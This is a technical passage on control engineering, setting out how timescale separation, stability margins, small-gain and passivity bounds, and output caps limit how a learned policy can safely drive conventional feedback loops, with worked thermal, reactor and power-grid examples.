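The bound depends on five constants. The last column gives their values for the loop z⁺ = 0.8z + 0.2x under the layer x⁺ = x − 0.5δz.

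| Constant | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L_FIX | How far the fast part's equilibrium moves per unit change in x | 1 |
| c_F | The fraction of the fast part's distance from equilibrium that remains after one step with x frozen | 0.8 |
| L_S | How much the proposed move changes per unit change in the fast state | 0.5 |
| L_R | How much the proposed move changes per unit change in x once the fast part has settled | 0.5 |
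| c_S | The fraction of its distance from the target that the reduced system removes in one full step (δ = 1) | 0.5 |

The stack converges at a geometric rate for every δ below both 1 and

δ̄ = c_S (1 − c_F) / (L_FIX L_S (c_S + L_R))

To prove this, Carnevale and colleagues follow two distances through one step. Let a be the distance of x from its final value, and b the distance of z from its present equilibrium. Then

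a⁺ ≤ (1 − δc_S) a + δL_S b

b⁺ ≤ δL_FIX L_R a + (c_F + δL_FIX L_S) b

In the first line, the layer moves x closer to its target, but with an error proportional to b, because it acts on a measurement that has not settled. In the second, the inner loop removes part of b, while each move of the layer adds to b by shifting the equilibrium. Both distances shrink to zero if δ is below δ̄.

For the loop in the table, δ̄ = 0.5 × 0.2 / (1 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.2. Testing the same loop directly gives a higher limit, δ < 2. The two equations form a matrix with trace 1.8 and determinant 0.8 + 0.1δ, and both of its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle as long as the determinant is below 1. The bound is sufficient for stability but ten times stricter than necessary for this loop.

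One reason is that the five constants contain no signs and do not identify the loop, so the bound has to cover every loop that shares them. For example, the loop z⁺ = 1.8x − 0.8z, which overshoots at every step, has the same five constants under the layer x⁺ = x + δ(0.5z − x). It becomes unstable when δ exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36, so no formula based on these constants alone could allow much more than 0.2.

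The strict bound doesn't slow the first loop, which converges fastest at δ = 0.1, where the error shrinks by about 10% a step. Above that value the loop starts to oscillate, and at δ = 1 the oscillations shrink by only 5% a step.

Carnevale and colleagues tested the bound in simulation on feedback optimisation, in which the slow layer repeatedly adjusts the plant's inputs to lower a measured objective. The system converged with δ just below the bound. With δ = 1 it became unstable, although the reduced system converged with the same step size, so stability of the reduced system does not guarantee stability of the full system. The simulations do not show how close the bound is to the true limit. For a plant of the kind they simulated that closes half of the gap to its steady state at each step, and an objective with curvatures between 1 and 5, their formula gives a bound of 0.05, while an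 eigenvalue calculation gives a true limit of 0.6.

The same formula holds on average when the steps are random, for example when a network loses some control messages. But the randomness must vanish at equilibrium, so the result does not cover persistent sensor noise.

The earlier *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (2019) also quantifies the separation required for feedback optimisation. According to the paper, engineers can apply its conditions without redesigning the existing stabilising controllers, which a mixed stack leaves unchanged.

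### From a safe reduced system to a safe stack

Convergence does not prevent a limit violation on the way. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, apply timescale separation to safety in the narrow sense, in which the system never leaves an allowed set. They start from a barrier function b(x), which is positive inside the allowed set and zero on its edge. The policy π has to satisfy the following condition on the reduced system:

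db/dt ≥ −α(b) + η

Here α(0) = 0 and α increases with b, so the system may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. The positive margin η strengthens the usual condition by requiring b to rise at a rate of at least η on the edge.

In the real stack the fast part is never exactly at equilibrium. Let r be its distance from equilibrium, scaled so that it equals the most by which this distance can reduce db/dt. The proof has three steps:

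1. The condition weakens to db/dt ≥ −α(b) + η − r, so it still protects the edge as long as r is at most η.
2. The mismatch obeys dr/dt ≤ −λr + d. The rate λ grows as ε shrinks, and the constant d comes from the slow part, which keeps moving the equilibrium. In the long run r therefore falls to d/λ or less.
3. If ε is small enough, d/λ is below η. When r starts above η, the certificate subtracts a penalty from b, so the system must start further from the edge.

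The result is a set of starting states from which the whole stack stays safe. The set grows as the inner loop gets faster, and in the limit it covers the region where the reduced system is safe.

Di Gregorio and colleagues also give the limit on ε explicitly. For an inner loop whose mismatch decays at rate k/ε under a frozen setpoint, their formula simplifies to

ε̄ = kη / (L_eq L_f (L_b v + η))

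L_eq is how far the inner loop's equilibrium moves per unit change in x when the policy chooses the setpoint. L_f is how strongly the mismatch affects the speed of x, L_b is the maximum slope of b, and v is the maximum speed of x in the reduced system.

In one example, a water tank must stay between 40 and 60 °C, and its temperature x follows that of its supply water with a time constant of one hour. The policy sets the supply to 50 °C plus L degrees for every degree the tank is below 50 °C, and a first-order inner loop tracks this setpoint. With b = 1 − ((x − 50)/10)² and the largest margin this policy can keep, the formula requires the inner loop's time constant to be below 30 minutes for L = 1 and below 10 minutes for L = 3, so tripling the strength of the policy's response requires the inner loop to be three times as fast.

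The theorem requires the policy to be continuously differentiable, with a fixed limit on how strongly it responds to a change in its input. The policy may read only the slow state, so the theorem does not cover a policy that also observes a quickly changing flow or pressure. The policy must also keep the margin η at every state in the certified region, which a high average reward does not show.

The safety limits must also apply to slow quantities, such as the tank's temperature. A limit on the pressure in the supply pipe does not qualify if that pressure belongs to the fast part.

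In a two-variable example, Di Gregorio and colleagues calculated a threshold of ε̄ = 0.101. They then simulated a two-joint robot arm, whose motor currents formed the fast part, at ten values of ε between 0.001 and 0.035. The arm avoided the obstacles at the smaller values and violated the safety limits at the larger ones. On a simulated six-joint arm, the fast part was an optimisation algorithm that computed a safe command, and slowing it down also led to violations. All these tests used hand-designed policies in simulation, so they support the argument about speed but do not show that a trained network can meet the conditions.

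### Loop speeds and learning rates

Papers on reinforcement learning also use the word "timescale" for how quickly a training program changes its parameters. In two-timescale stochastic approximation, the program updates two sets of parameters with step sizes of different orders, so that one set nearly converges while the other hardly changes. The mathematics is closely related to that of nested control loops. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the fast parameters approach an equilibrium set by the slow ones and then follow it, much as an inner loop follows a moving setpoint. This result applies to training and does not limit how fast the finished policy moves a setpoint.

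Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use both kinds of separation. A high-level policy picks a goal every T steps, and a low-level policy acts at every step to reach it, so T is the ratio of the two loop speeds. Each policy also has its own learning step size, and the convergence proof relies on the difference between these step sizes. They call the updates stable if the learned values stay finite, which is different from a plant returning to rest after a disturbance.

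*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses three timescales, all of them in training. Training updates the policy fastest, a learned stability certificate more slowly, and the weight on constraint violations slowest. The policy adds a correction to a conventional controller's torque command, so the three training rates do not put its actions on a different timescale from the controller's.

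The two kinds of separation are independent. A policy trained with tiny updates may still write a new setpoint every second to a loop that needs five minutes to settle. A policy that acts once an hour gives such a loop time to settle even if engineers retrain the policy drastically every night, although its response to errors may change from one day to the next.

### The price of a slow layer

A layer that moves slowly enough to leave the inner loop undisturbed cannot correct fast disturbances. Suppose that in the two-lag loop, with τ = 60 seconds and Kτ = 0.1, a disturbance appears only in the outer layer's measurement, so the inner loop does not respond. If this measurement suddenly shifts by 1 °C, the outer layer moves the setpoint by at most 0.2 °C in the first two minutes. If the shift lasts only that long, the correction comes too late to help much.

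The layer roughly halves a repeating swing with a two-hour period, but it enlarges one with a ten-minute period by about 11% because its corrections arrive late enough to add to the disturbance. Raising K would speed up the response but reduce the stability margin. The inner loops and interlocks must therefore still handle fast disturbances, and they need sensors that can detect them.

For this reason, some researchers look for stability conditions that do not require a gap in speed between the plant and controller. In *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, Bianchi and Dörfler (2024) note that relying on the usual guarantees may worsen both the transient behaviour and the response to disturbances. They prove stability under a condition that does not depend on the plant's time constant. *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time Stability*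 (2025) also removes the need for separation in feedback optimisation, under suitable assumptions on the plant and controller. It uses small-gain theory, which restricts how strongly the plant and controller amplify each other's signals rather than their speeds.

Such a restriction can leave a large error uncorrected. Suppose, for example, that the layer above the two lags sets the setpoint to −k times the measured value instead of integrating the error. The lags never amplify a signal, so the loop is stable for any k below 1, whatever τ is. But like any purely proportional controller, it leaves an offset, which here is more than half of a constant disturbance. The integrating layer leaves no offset, provided it moves slowly enough.

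## Stability margins as a limit on the learned layer

The limit on Kτ holds for a layer whose response the engineer knows exactly. A neural network may respond three times as strongly to some errors as to others, and it may receive its readings late. A stability margin measures how much extra gain, phase lag or delay a feedback loop tolerates before it becomes unstable, which gives the engineer a number to check the learned layer against.

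### Gain, phase and delay margins

Take the same loop as before, with two lags of τ = 60 seconds and a layer that moves the setpoint at K times the error. Suppose a sine wave of frequency ω travels once around this loop. The loop multiplies the size of the wave by

|L| = K / (ω(1 + τ²ω²))

and delays it by 90° + 2 arctan(τω), where 360° is a full cycle. As before, a wave that returns half a cycle late and at full size never dies out. Each margin measures the distance from this condition in a different way:

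- The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can grow. The delay reaches 180° at τω = 1, where |L| is Kτ/2, so the gain margin is 2/(Kτ).
- The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the delay to 180° at the frequency where |L| = 1.
- The delay margin is the same lag in seconds, which is the phase margin in radians divided by that frequency.

| | Kτ = 0.2 | Kτ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
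| Gain margin | 10 | 2 |
| Period of the wave at which \|L\| = 1 | 33 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Phase margin | 68° | 21° |
| Delay margin | 370 seconds | 33 seconds |

If the policy responded three times as strongly as the design assumes, only the first loop would stay stable. The two loops differ most in delay margin, because the faster loop has a smaller phase margin and its cycle is shorter, so each degree of phase lasts less time.

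*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) lists a gain margin of 2 (6 decibels) and a phase margin of 45° as typical requirements. The loop with Kτ = 1 has enough gain margin but too little phase margin. To keep a 45° phase margin, Kτ must stay below about 0.49, so an error of 1 °C may move the setpoint by at most 0.49 °C a minute, about a quarter of the speed at which the loop becomes unstable.

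### What a five-minute update interval costs

Many learned layers act at intervals. If a layer reads the temperature every five minutes and holds the setpoint between readings, the setpoint is between zero and five minutes old. Its average age is 2.5 minutes, so the interval acts roughly like an extra delay of that length.

At Kτ = 0.2 the loop remains stable with this delay, which reduces the phase margin by 28° to about 41°. An exact calculation for the sampled loop also shows that it is stable. Because K × 300 seconds = 1, each update moves the setpoint by the full error. The inner loop then has five time constants to settle, so one update removes almost the whole error. But the gain margin falls from 10 to about 2.2.

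At Kτ = 1, the delay is more than four times the delay margin. Each update now moves the setpoint by five times the error, so a 1 °C error becomes about −3.7 °C at the next update and 14 °C at the one after.

In the earlier example where acting less often removed the oscillation, the policy corrected the same fraction of the error at each update. Here K is fixed instead, so a layer that updates less often makes a larger change each time.

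### The disk margin

Gain and phase margins each measure tolerance to a single error, with everything else correct. The loop with Kτ = 1 stays stable if the gain is 50% too high or if there is a delay of 15 seconds, but not with both, because at the higher gain the delay margin is only about 10 seconds.

The disk margin covers both errors at once. It multiplies the loop's response by a complex number f, whose size changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase. In the symmetric version, which treats increases and decreases in gain alike,

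f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ), with |δ| < α

Here δ is any complex number smaller in size than α, and the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every such f. Seiler and colleagues give a formula for it, which in the symmetric case amounts to

α = the minimum over all frequencies of 2 |1 + L| / |1 − L|

A loop with a disk margin of α is guaranteed to stay stable if its gain changes by a factor of up to (2 + α)/(2 − α) in either direction, or if its phase changes by up to 2 arctan(α/2). The guarantee also covers simultaneous gain and phase changes that stay inside the disk. As Kτ rises from 0.2 to 1, α falls from 1.15 to 0.33, which reduces the guaranteed gain tolerance from a factor of 3.7 to 1.39 and the phase tolerance from 60° to 18.5°.

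Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that looks robust by the classical measures, with a phase margin of 45° and stability for any gain between 0.2 and 2.1 times the nominal value. Yet a small combined change in gain and phase makes it unstable. They explain that hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem. Automated design over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop less robust to combined errors. This concern applies especially to neural networks, which are a very rich class.

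Testing one channel at a time can make a system with several inputs and outputs look more robust than it is. For example, a policy that writes twelve setpoints can respond too strongly in all twelve at once, which single-channel tests would not show.

Gain and phase margins come from linear theory, but a neural network is nonlinear. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) extend the disk margin by letting the error δ be any system, even nonlinear or time-varying, that amplifies signals by less than α. They then train networks with a required disk margin of 0.353, equivalent to about 3 decibels of gain or 20° of phase. The loop with Kτ = 1 would narrowly fail this requirement.

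Requiring a guaranteed stability margin lowered the reward on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod. Out of a maximum of 4,000, networks without any margin requirement reached about 3,000 and the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250. That network still did better than a linear controller with the same guarantee, which reached only about 1,500.

### Good performance does not imply a margin

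An excellent reward does not guarantee that a policy has any stability margin. A well-known example from control theory is LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, which minimises the expected value of a quadratic cost for a linear plant with random disturbances and noisy measurements. Engineers can compute an LQG controller exactly, so any fragility in it does not come from imperfect training.

A linear-quadratic regulator that measures the plant's whole state always has a phase margin of at least 60° and tolerates a halving of the gain. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margins are guaranteed when the controller must estimate the state from noisy measurements.

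Doyle's example is a plant with two state variables. Let q be the weight of the plant's deviation in the cost, and σ the intensity of the random disturbance. The optimal loop becomes unstable once the plant's gain exceeds its nominal value by the fraction

1 / (df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

With q = σ = 1, the margin is 5.6%. With q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10, so the loop cannot tolerate a gain error above 1%. Larger values of q and σ make the margin arbitrarily small, though the controller remains optimal for the modeled plant. Doyle adds that plants that are stable without control can have the same problem, and that designers must test the margins of each design.

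A reinforcement-learning program with the same plant, noise and cost would approach this fragile controller as its training improved. The reward would not reflect the fragility, because the simulator's gain is exactly right. The example shows that a high reward is not evidence of a large stability margin, but it does not show that trained policies usually have small ones.

### The small-gain theorem and a residual policy

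Margins for a known linear loop still leave open how strongly a policy may respond if little else is known about it. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, gives an answer. Write ‖y‖ for the 2-norm of a signal y, and define a system's gain as the most by which it can amplify this norm, which is the smallest γ in the earlier definition of finite gain. As *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) states the theorem, two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ form a stable feedback loop if

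γ₁γ₂ < 1

provided that the loop has a unique solution for every input. The systems may be nonlinear and may have memory.

For a residual policy, one of the two systems is the conventional loop and the other is the policy. Suppose the conventional layer keeps integrating the error, and the policy reads the deviation y from the target and adds a correction p to the setpoint. Let M be the most by which the conventional loop amplifies a signal injected at that point, and ρ the policy's gain. If a disturbance d enters at the same point, then

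‖y‖ ≤ M(‖d‖ + ‖p‖) ≤ M‖d‖ + Mρ‖y‖

and therefore, as long as Mρ is below 1,

‖y‖ ≤ M‖d‖ / (1 − Mρ)

For M = 2.5, the theorem guarantees that the deviation caused by a passing disturbance dies away if the policy's gain, ρ, is below 1/2.5 = 0.4, which means that a deviation of 1 °C changes the correction by less than 0.4 °C. The whole stack may amplify disturbances more as ρ approaches that limit, by a factor of at most 5 when ρ is 0.2, 10 when ρ is 0.3, and 100 when ρ is 0.39.

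M depends on how fast the conventional layer moves. In the loop with two lags, as Kτ rises from 0.2 to 1 to 1.14, M rises from 1.13 to 2.1 to 2.5, and the limit on the policy's gain falls from 0.89 to 0.47 to 0.4. The limit on a learned correction is therefore lower when the conventional loop has small margins.

The policy must also output zero when the deviation is zero. Otherwise it has no finite gain in this sense, and it pushes the plant even when there is no deviation to correct. Similarly, Junnarkar and colleagues leave the bias terms out of their networks so that the controller does not shift the equilibrium.

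### Why the bound is strict, and how to relax it

The small-gain theorem depends only on the strength of the policy's response, not on its direction or timing. In the loop with Kτ = 1.14, a policy that adds c times the deviation to the setpoint pushes the wrong way and makes the loop unstable once c exceeds 0.43, which is close to the theorem's limit of 0.4. The theorem gives the same limit for a policy that subtracts c times the deviation, although that policy leaves the loop stable for every positive c.

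If only a policy's gain is known, the limit cannot be raised, because a policy with a gain just above 0.4 and the right timing can amplify the loop's natural oscillation, which has a period of about eight minutes. An engineer who wants a looser limit has to supply more information about the policy.

A passive system never releases more energy than it has received and stored, where energy means the product of its input and output, accumulated over time. Two passive systems connected in a negative feedback loop form another passive system, whatever their gains. *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics* (2026) points out that a passive controller can therefore keep a robot stable even when the model of the robot is inaccurate.

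A policy whose correction always opposes the deviation is passive. The conventional loop is not passive, because with two lags in the inner loop it delays swings with periods below about six minutes by more than a quarter of a cycle. A very strong correction to such a swing arrives too late. If the inner loop had only one lag, the conventional loop would also be passive, and the policy could respond with any finite strength.

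Integral quadratic constraints cover cases like this. Each constraint is an inequality about the policy's input and output, added up over time, and an engineer may use several together. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, apply a 1997 theorem by Megretski and Rantzer, which establishes stability if the conventional loop satisfies a matching inequality at every frequency. For the loop with two lags and Kτ = 1.14, three descriptions of the policy give very different results:

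| What the engineer knows | Inequality | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is at most ρ | ∫ (ρ²y² − p²) dt ≥ 0 | ρ below 0.4 |
| The correction opposes the deviation | ∫ −py dt ≥ 0 | Nothing, because the loop is not passive |
| It opposes the deviation and is at most b times as large | ∫ −p(p + by) dt ≥ 0 | b up to about 5 |

If both the direction and the maximum strength of the policy's correction are known, the correction can be about twelve times as strong as the small-gain limit. This holds even if the policy is nonlinear and changes over time, as long as its correction stays between zero and −b times the current deviation.

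Jin and Lavaei found smaller but still considerable increases in the certified limit on two simulated tasks in which several policies add corrections to an existing stabilising controller. They express the limit as a Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a policy's output per unit change in its input. In the first task, four aircraft had to fly in formation, and each could measure only its distance from its neighbours. A plain gain bound certified Lipschitz constants up to 0.8. Accounting for which measurements each policy did not receive raised this to 1.2, and adding the sign of each response raised it to 2.5. In the second task, which regulated the frequency of a model of the New England power grid, the same steps raised the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 and then 1.1.

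The signs of the policies' responses came from observations during training, so the largest limits apply only while later versions keep responding in the same directions. If an update reverses the direction of a response, the policy leaves the certified set even if its gain stays small.

Policies trained with the limits still improved on the existing controllers alone, reducing the cost from 58.3 to 41.0 in the formation task and from 50.8 to 23.9 in the grid task. On the grid, policies trained without a limit did slightly better at first, but their performance started to decline after about 500 training rounds. As their Lipschitz constants kept growing, they eventually lost all the earlier improvement and began to destabilise the grid.

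Dissipativity generalises both the gain bound and passivity by allowing other definitions of the energy flowing in and out. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) learns suitable energy functions from data, because an earlier passivity-based design for neural PI controllers required engineers to know them already. For policies that are not passive by construction, *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) notes that a filter between the policy and the low-level controller can enforce passivity. Training the policy to save energy does not guarantee passivity, because the policy remains a black box.

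A strict bound can also make the learned layer useless. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) describes a worst-case bound that certified stability but passed only a small percentage of the correction a robot arm needed. The bound was this strict partly because it allowed for a policy that pushes in exactly the wrong direction, although training rewards the policy for cancelling the disturbance. Excluding that case permits larger corrections, but the guarantee then depends on the training having worked.

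### What an authority limit alone guarantees

If the engineer knows nothing about the policy's response, a cap on its output still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) applies this idea by keeping a competent stabilising controller unchanged and adding a learned correction of limited size.

Suppose the conventional loop is linear and stable, and h(s) is its response at a time s after a brief unit pulse in the correction. The deviation that the policy causes is the sum of its responses to all earlier corrections:

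y(t) = ∫ h(s) p(t − s) ds

If the correction never exceeds ū in either direction, then

|y(t)| ≤ N ū, where N = ∫ |h(s)| ds

N is finite because the response of a stable linear loop decays exponentially. Like the earlier bound on tracking error, this bound holds for any policy. However, it limits the distance from the target itself, because the conventional layer keeps correcting the setpoint.

For the loop with two lags, N is about 1.55 at Kτ = 0.2, so a correction capped at 0.5 °C can cause a deviation of at most 0.8 °C. At Kτ = 1, N is about 2.7 and the maximum deviation rises to 1.4 °C. A constant correction does much less harm because the integrating layer eventually cancels it. The worst policy reverses its correction about every four minutes, in time with the loop's own oscillation.

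The deviation stays bounded but may not shrink to zero. At Kτ = 1, a policy that always adds 0.5 °C in the direction of the deviation keeps the temperature swinging indefinitely by about 1.3 °C either side of the target, which is close to the worst case. To guarantee convergence, the engineer must also limit how strongly the policy responds to the deviation, as in the small-gain theorem.

### Where the guarantee fails

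The bound assumes that the conventional loop responds linearly to deviations of any size. If the plant is unstable and the actuator is limited, a large deviation can violate this assumption and leave the loop unable to recover.

A hypothetical chemical reactor produces more heat as it gets hotter. For each degree above its operating point, it warms by a further 1 °C a minute. The cooling system can remove at most 10 °C a minute beyond its normal output, and the conventional controller uses 2 °C a minute of this extra cooling for each degree above the operating point. A disturbance adds 3 °C a minute. Under the conventional controller alone, the reactor settles 3 °C above its operating point.

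Full cooling can balance the reactor only up to an excess of 7 °C, where the reaction adds 7 °C a minute and the disturbance adds 3. Suppose a residual policy may change the cooling by up to 5 °C a minute. The linear formula, which ignores this limit, predicts an excess of at most 3 + 5 = 8 °C. If the policy reduces the cooling by its full allowance, the excess passes 7 °C and the temperature runs away. Switching the policy off afterwards doesn't help, because even full cooling is then too weak. A cap below 4 °C a minute would have kept the excess below 7 °C. On unstable plants, the engineer therefore has to derive the cap from the actuator's remaining capacity as well as from N.

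Saturation weakens the guarantee on stable plants too. Suppose a heater runs at its 100% limit on a cold day, and each 10 points of output keep the room 2 °C warmer. If a policy subtracts 10 points, the conventional controller has no spare output to compensate, and the room stays 2 °C colder for as long as the correction lasts. Below the limit, the controller's integral term would have removed the error. The effect is still bounded, but the bound now depends on the room's response without feedback. Integral windup can also cause an overshoot after the correction ends.

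An arbitrarily small change in the input to a threshold rule can cause a full step in its output, so no finite gain describes the rule. For example, if a second chiller starts when the load exceeds 80%, a policy that raises the load from 79.9% to 80.1% can switch on that chiller.

An engineer can still use the bound to keep the policy from reaching a threshold. Suppose backup heating starts when the temperature is 1.5 °C below target. Without other disturbances, capping the policy's corrections at 1.5/N prevents it from starting the backup heating. This cap is 0.97 °C at Kτ = 0.2 and 0.55 °C at Kτ = 1. If the weather alone can cause a deviation of 1 °C, only 0.5 °C remains for the policy, and the caps shrink to a third of those values.

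## Assumptions a fixed learned policy breaks

An authority limit bounds the deviation that any policy can cause, but it does not ensure that the deviation dies away. Bounds that do ensure this rely on assumptions about how the policy responds. A neural network can violate all of these assumptions even when its parameters are fixed. Hand-written rules violate most of them too, but an engineer can usually find the violation in the formula.

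### A known and moderate gain

The limit on Kτ and the small-gain theorem both depend on the policy's strongest response to a small change in its input, which can be much larger than its average response. Suppose a policy lowers the setpoint by 1/300 °C per second when the temperature is 1 °C too high, and raises it at the same rate when the temperature is 1 °C too low. Its average slope over this range is 1/300 per second. In the loop with two lags of τ = 60 seconds, this gives Kτ = 0.2 and a gain margin of 10. But if the policy makes the whole change between −0.1 and +0.1 °C, its slope there is ten times as steep. Kτ then reaches 2, the stability limit, although the policy's response to a 1 °C error is the same.

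Ordinary training does not prevent such steep places. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that the weights of a conventional policy network can grow arbitrarily, which can increase the gain. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) searched trained policies for the small input change with the largest effect. They found a gain of at least 738 in an ordinary network that played the video game Pong. In networks whose structure capped the gain at 20, they found at most 16.6, and the best of these networks played just as well. The inputs were pixels, so 738 is not an estimate of the gain for temperature inputs, but it shows how high an unrestricted gain can rise without improving the score.

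Such a search gives only a lower bound, because it may miss a steeper place. Computing the exact value is impractical for large networks, so engineers calculate an upper bound, which may be far above the true value. For one type of network with a certified gain of 10, the search found no gain above 2.78.

A high gain also makes a policy less tolerant of delay. Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. An unrestricted policy scored −153, and one with its gain capped at 4 scored almost the same, at −157. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, only the capped policy could still keep the pendulum upright.

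An engineer can read the gain of a hand-written PI controller from its settings. A hand-written lookup table may have steep segments, but an engineer can find the steepest one from the table.

### Continuity

Tikhonov's theorem excludes policies whose output jumps, and the small-gain theorem does not apply to them because a jump has no finite gain. Most neural networks are continuous functions, but a policy that scores a list of candidate actions and sends the best one, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, can jump when two candidates score almost equally. A continuous network can also be steep enough to behave like a switch.

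Suppose a policy lowers the setpoint at M = 0.01 °C per second whenever the temperature is above target, and raises it at the same speed whenever the temperature is below. In the loop with two lags, the temperature then never settles. The describing-function method, which is an approximation, estimates the size and period of the resulting cycle:

1. Assume that the temperature swings as a sine wave of amplitude A. The policy's output is then a square wave between −M and +M.
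2. Keep only the sine wave in this square wave that has the same period. Its amplitude is 4M/π.
3. For a swing of this size, the policy acts like an integrating layer with K = 4M/(πA).
4. A swing neither grows nor shrinks when K is at the stability limit, 2/τ, where the loop oscillates at the frequency 1/τ. Setting 4M/(πA) = 2/τ gives A = 2Mτ/π.

With τ = 60 seconds, the amplitude is about 0.38 °C and the period, 2πτ, is about 377 seconds. The loop tends towards this cycle because a larger swing lowers K and shrinks, while a smaller one raises K and grows. The approximation is good here because the loop weakens fast waves much more than slow ones, so the largest wave that step 2 leaves out contributes only about 2% as much to the temperature as the wave it keeps. An exact calculation gives an amplitude of 0.395 °C and a period of 385 seconds.

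A lower maximum speed makes the cycle smaller but doesn't remove it, since the amplitude is proportional to M. Changing the speed gradually does remove it. If the policy's output rises in a straight line from −0.01 to +0.01 °C per second across a band around the target, the loop settles once the band extends more than 0.3 °C to either side, because the slope is then below 2/τ.

There is a theoretical reason to expect trained policies to switch between extreme actions. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) consider systems in which the action a enters linearly and must stay between −1 and 1 in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*. If the reward depends only on the state, the best action at each moment maximises a quantity of the form c × a, so it is 1 when c is positive and −1 when c is negative. Engineers call this bang-bang control. A cost proportional to the size of the action adds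 zero as a third choice, and only a cost that rises more steeply, such as the square of the action, generally favours intermediate values. An electricity bill is roughly proportional to the power used, so a reward based on energy cost may also encourage switching.

Seyde and colleagues found that, on simulated robots, policies free to choose any value often converged to the extremes. Policies limited to the extremes generally performed about as well.

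The output of hand-written rules can also jump, which makes a thermostat cycle a heater on and off. Engineers expect this and often add a dead band, a range of error within which the rule does nothing. By the same approximation, the cycle in the example disappears if the policy leaves the setpoint unchanged whenever the error is below about 0.2 °C.

### A steady state that the policy reaches

The convergence proof of Carnevale and colleagues assumes a state in which the plant and the layer are both at rest. A trained policy may have no such state, or may not stay there. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by running pairs of simulations from almost identical starting points. The distance between the runs changes roughly as exp(λt), so they come together when λ is negative and, when it is positive, drift apart until they no longer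 resemble each other.

Policies from two common training algorithms had a negative λ on three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Policies from a third algorithm, Dreamer V3, had a positive λ even on these tasks. These policies kept the system circling within a region of high reward instead of letting it come to rest. On four tasks with simulated walking and running robots, all three algorithms produced policies with a positive λ. One of the four tasks was to stand still, so the robot would be expected to come to rest in that task, though not while walking.

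A fixed policy can also hold a room at the wrong temperature. Suppose that it is 0 °C outside and a policy trained in a simulator sends water at 45 °C to keep a room at 21 °C. If the real radiators deliver 10% less heat and the policy keeps sending water at 45 °C, the room settles at 19.8 °C and stays there. The integral term of a PI controller would keep raising the water temperature until the error was zero, but a network that reads only present measurements has no such term.

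A policy that receives the accumulated error as an extra input may still ignore it. According to *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023), a policy trained on a single simulation model typically learns the right output for each setpoint instead. The paper proposes training on many different models, so that the policy can't succeed by memorising one. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) also extends the policy's inputs, and penalises the proportional and integral parts of the action separately.

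In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a policy for small drones learned in simulation to use the accumulated error, but a steady error remained in flight tests. Stronger integration, different rewards and training with disturbances all failed to eliminate it. The researchers eliminated it by estimating the error and adding the estimate to the target, which amounts to placing a conventional correction around the policy. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) adds a separate integrator to the network's output, which removes the steady error for any network weights, as long as the loop is stable.

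A hand-written on/off rule never settles, and a fixed, hand-written table that sets the water temperature from the outdoor temperature leaves the same kind of offset as the network in the radiator example.

### Slow updates and slow action

Timescale separation requires the layer's output to move slowly. A long interval between updates is not enough, because each update may be a large step. Suppose a policy sets the target for a water-pressure loop every 15 minutes. After a disturbance, the pressure swings with a period of ten seconds, and each swing is about half the size of the one before. The interval between updates is 90 times the swing period. But if one update raises the setpoint by 20 kPa, the pressure rises to 35 kPa above its old value before it settles. A pressure switch set to trip at 30 kPa above the old value would shut down the pump. If the policy spread the same change evenly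 over 100 seconds, the pressure would overshoot by less than 1 kPa.

*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) trained policies to run a heat pump and tested them on a standard building simulator. Each policy set the compressor's output, from zero to full capacity, every 15 minutes. A policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) mostly switched between off and full. In the period of highest heating demand, it started the compressor 4.29 times a day, compared with 1.07 for the simulator's built-in controller, even though the reward penalised every start. A policy trained with SAC (soft actor-critic) on the same reward never switched the compressor off.

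Slow sampling can also mislead the policy. If a temperature swings with a period of 14 minutes and the policy reads it every 15 minutes, each reading comes one minute later in the cycle than the last. The readings look like a slow swing with a period of three and a half hours, and the policy may move the setpoint to correct a trend that does not exist.

A stability proof therefore has to include the sampling rule. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* for a network that receives a new measurement only when the plant's state has changed enough, and holds its output in between. The guarantee covers a limited region around an assumed resting state, and its size depends on the rule's settings, so an engineer who changes the rule has to repeat the proof.

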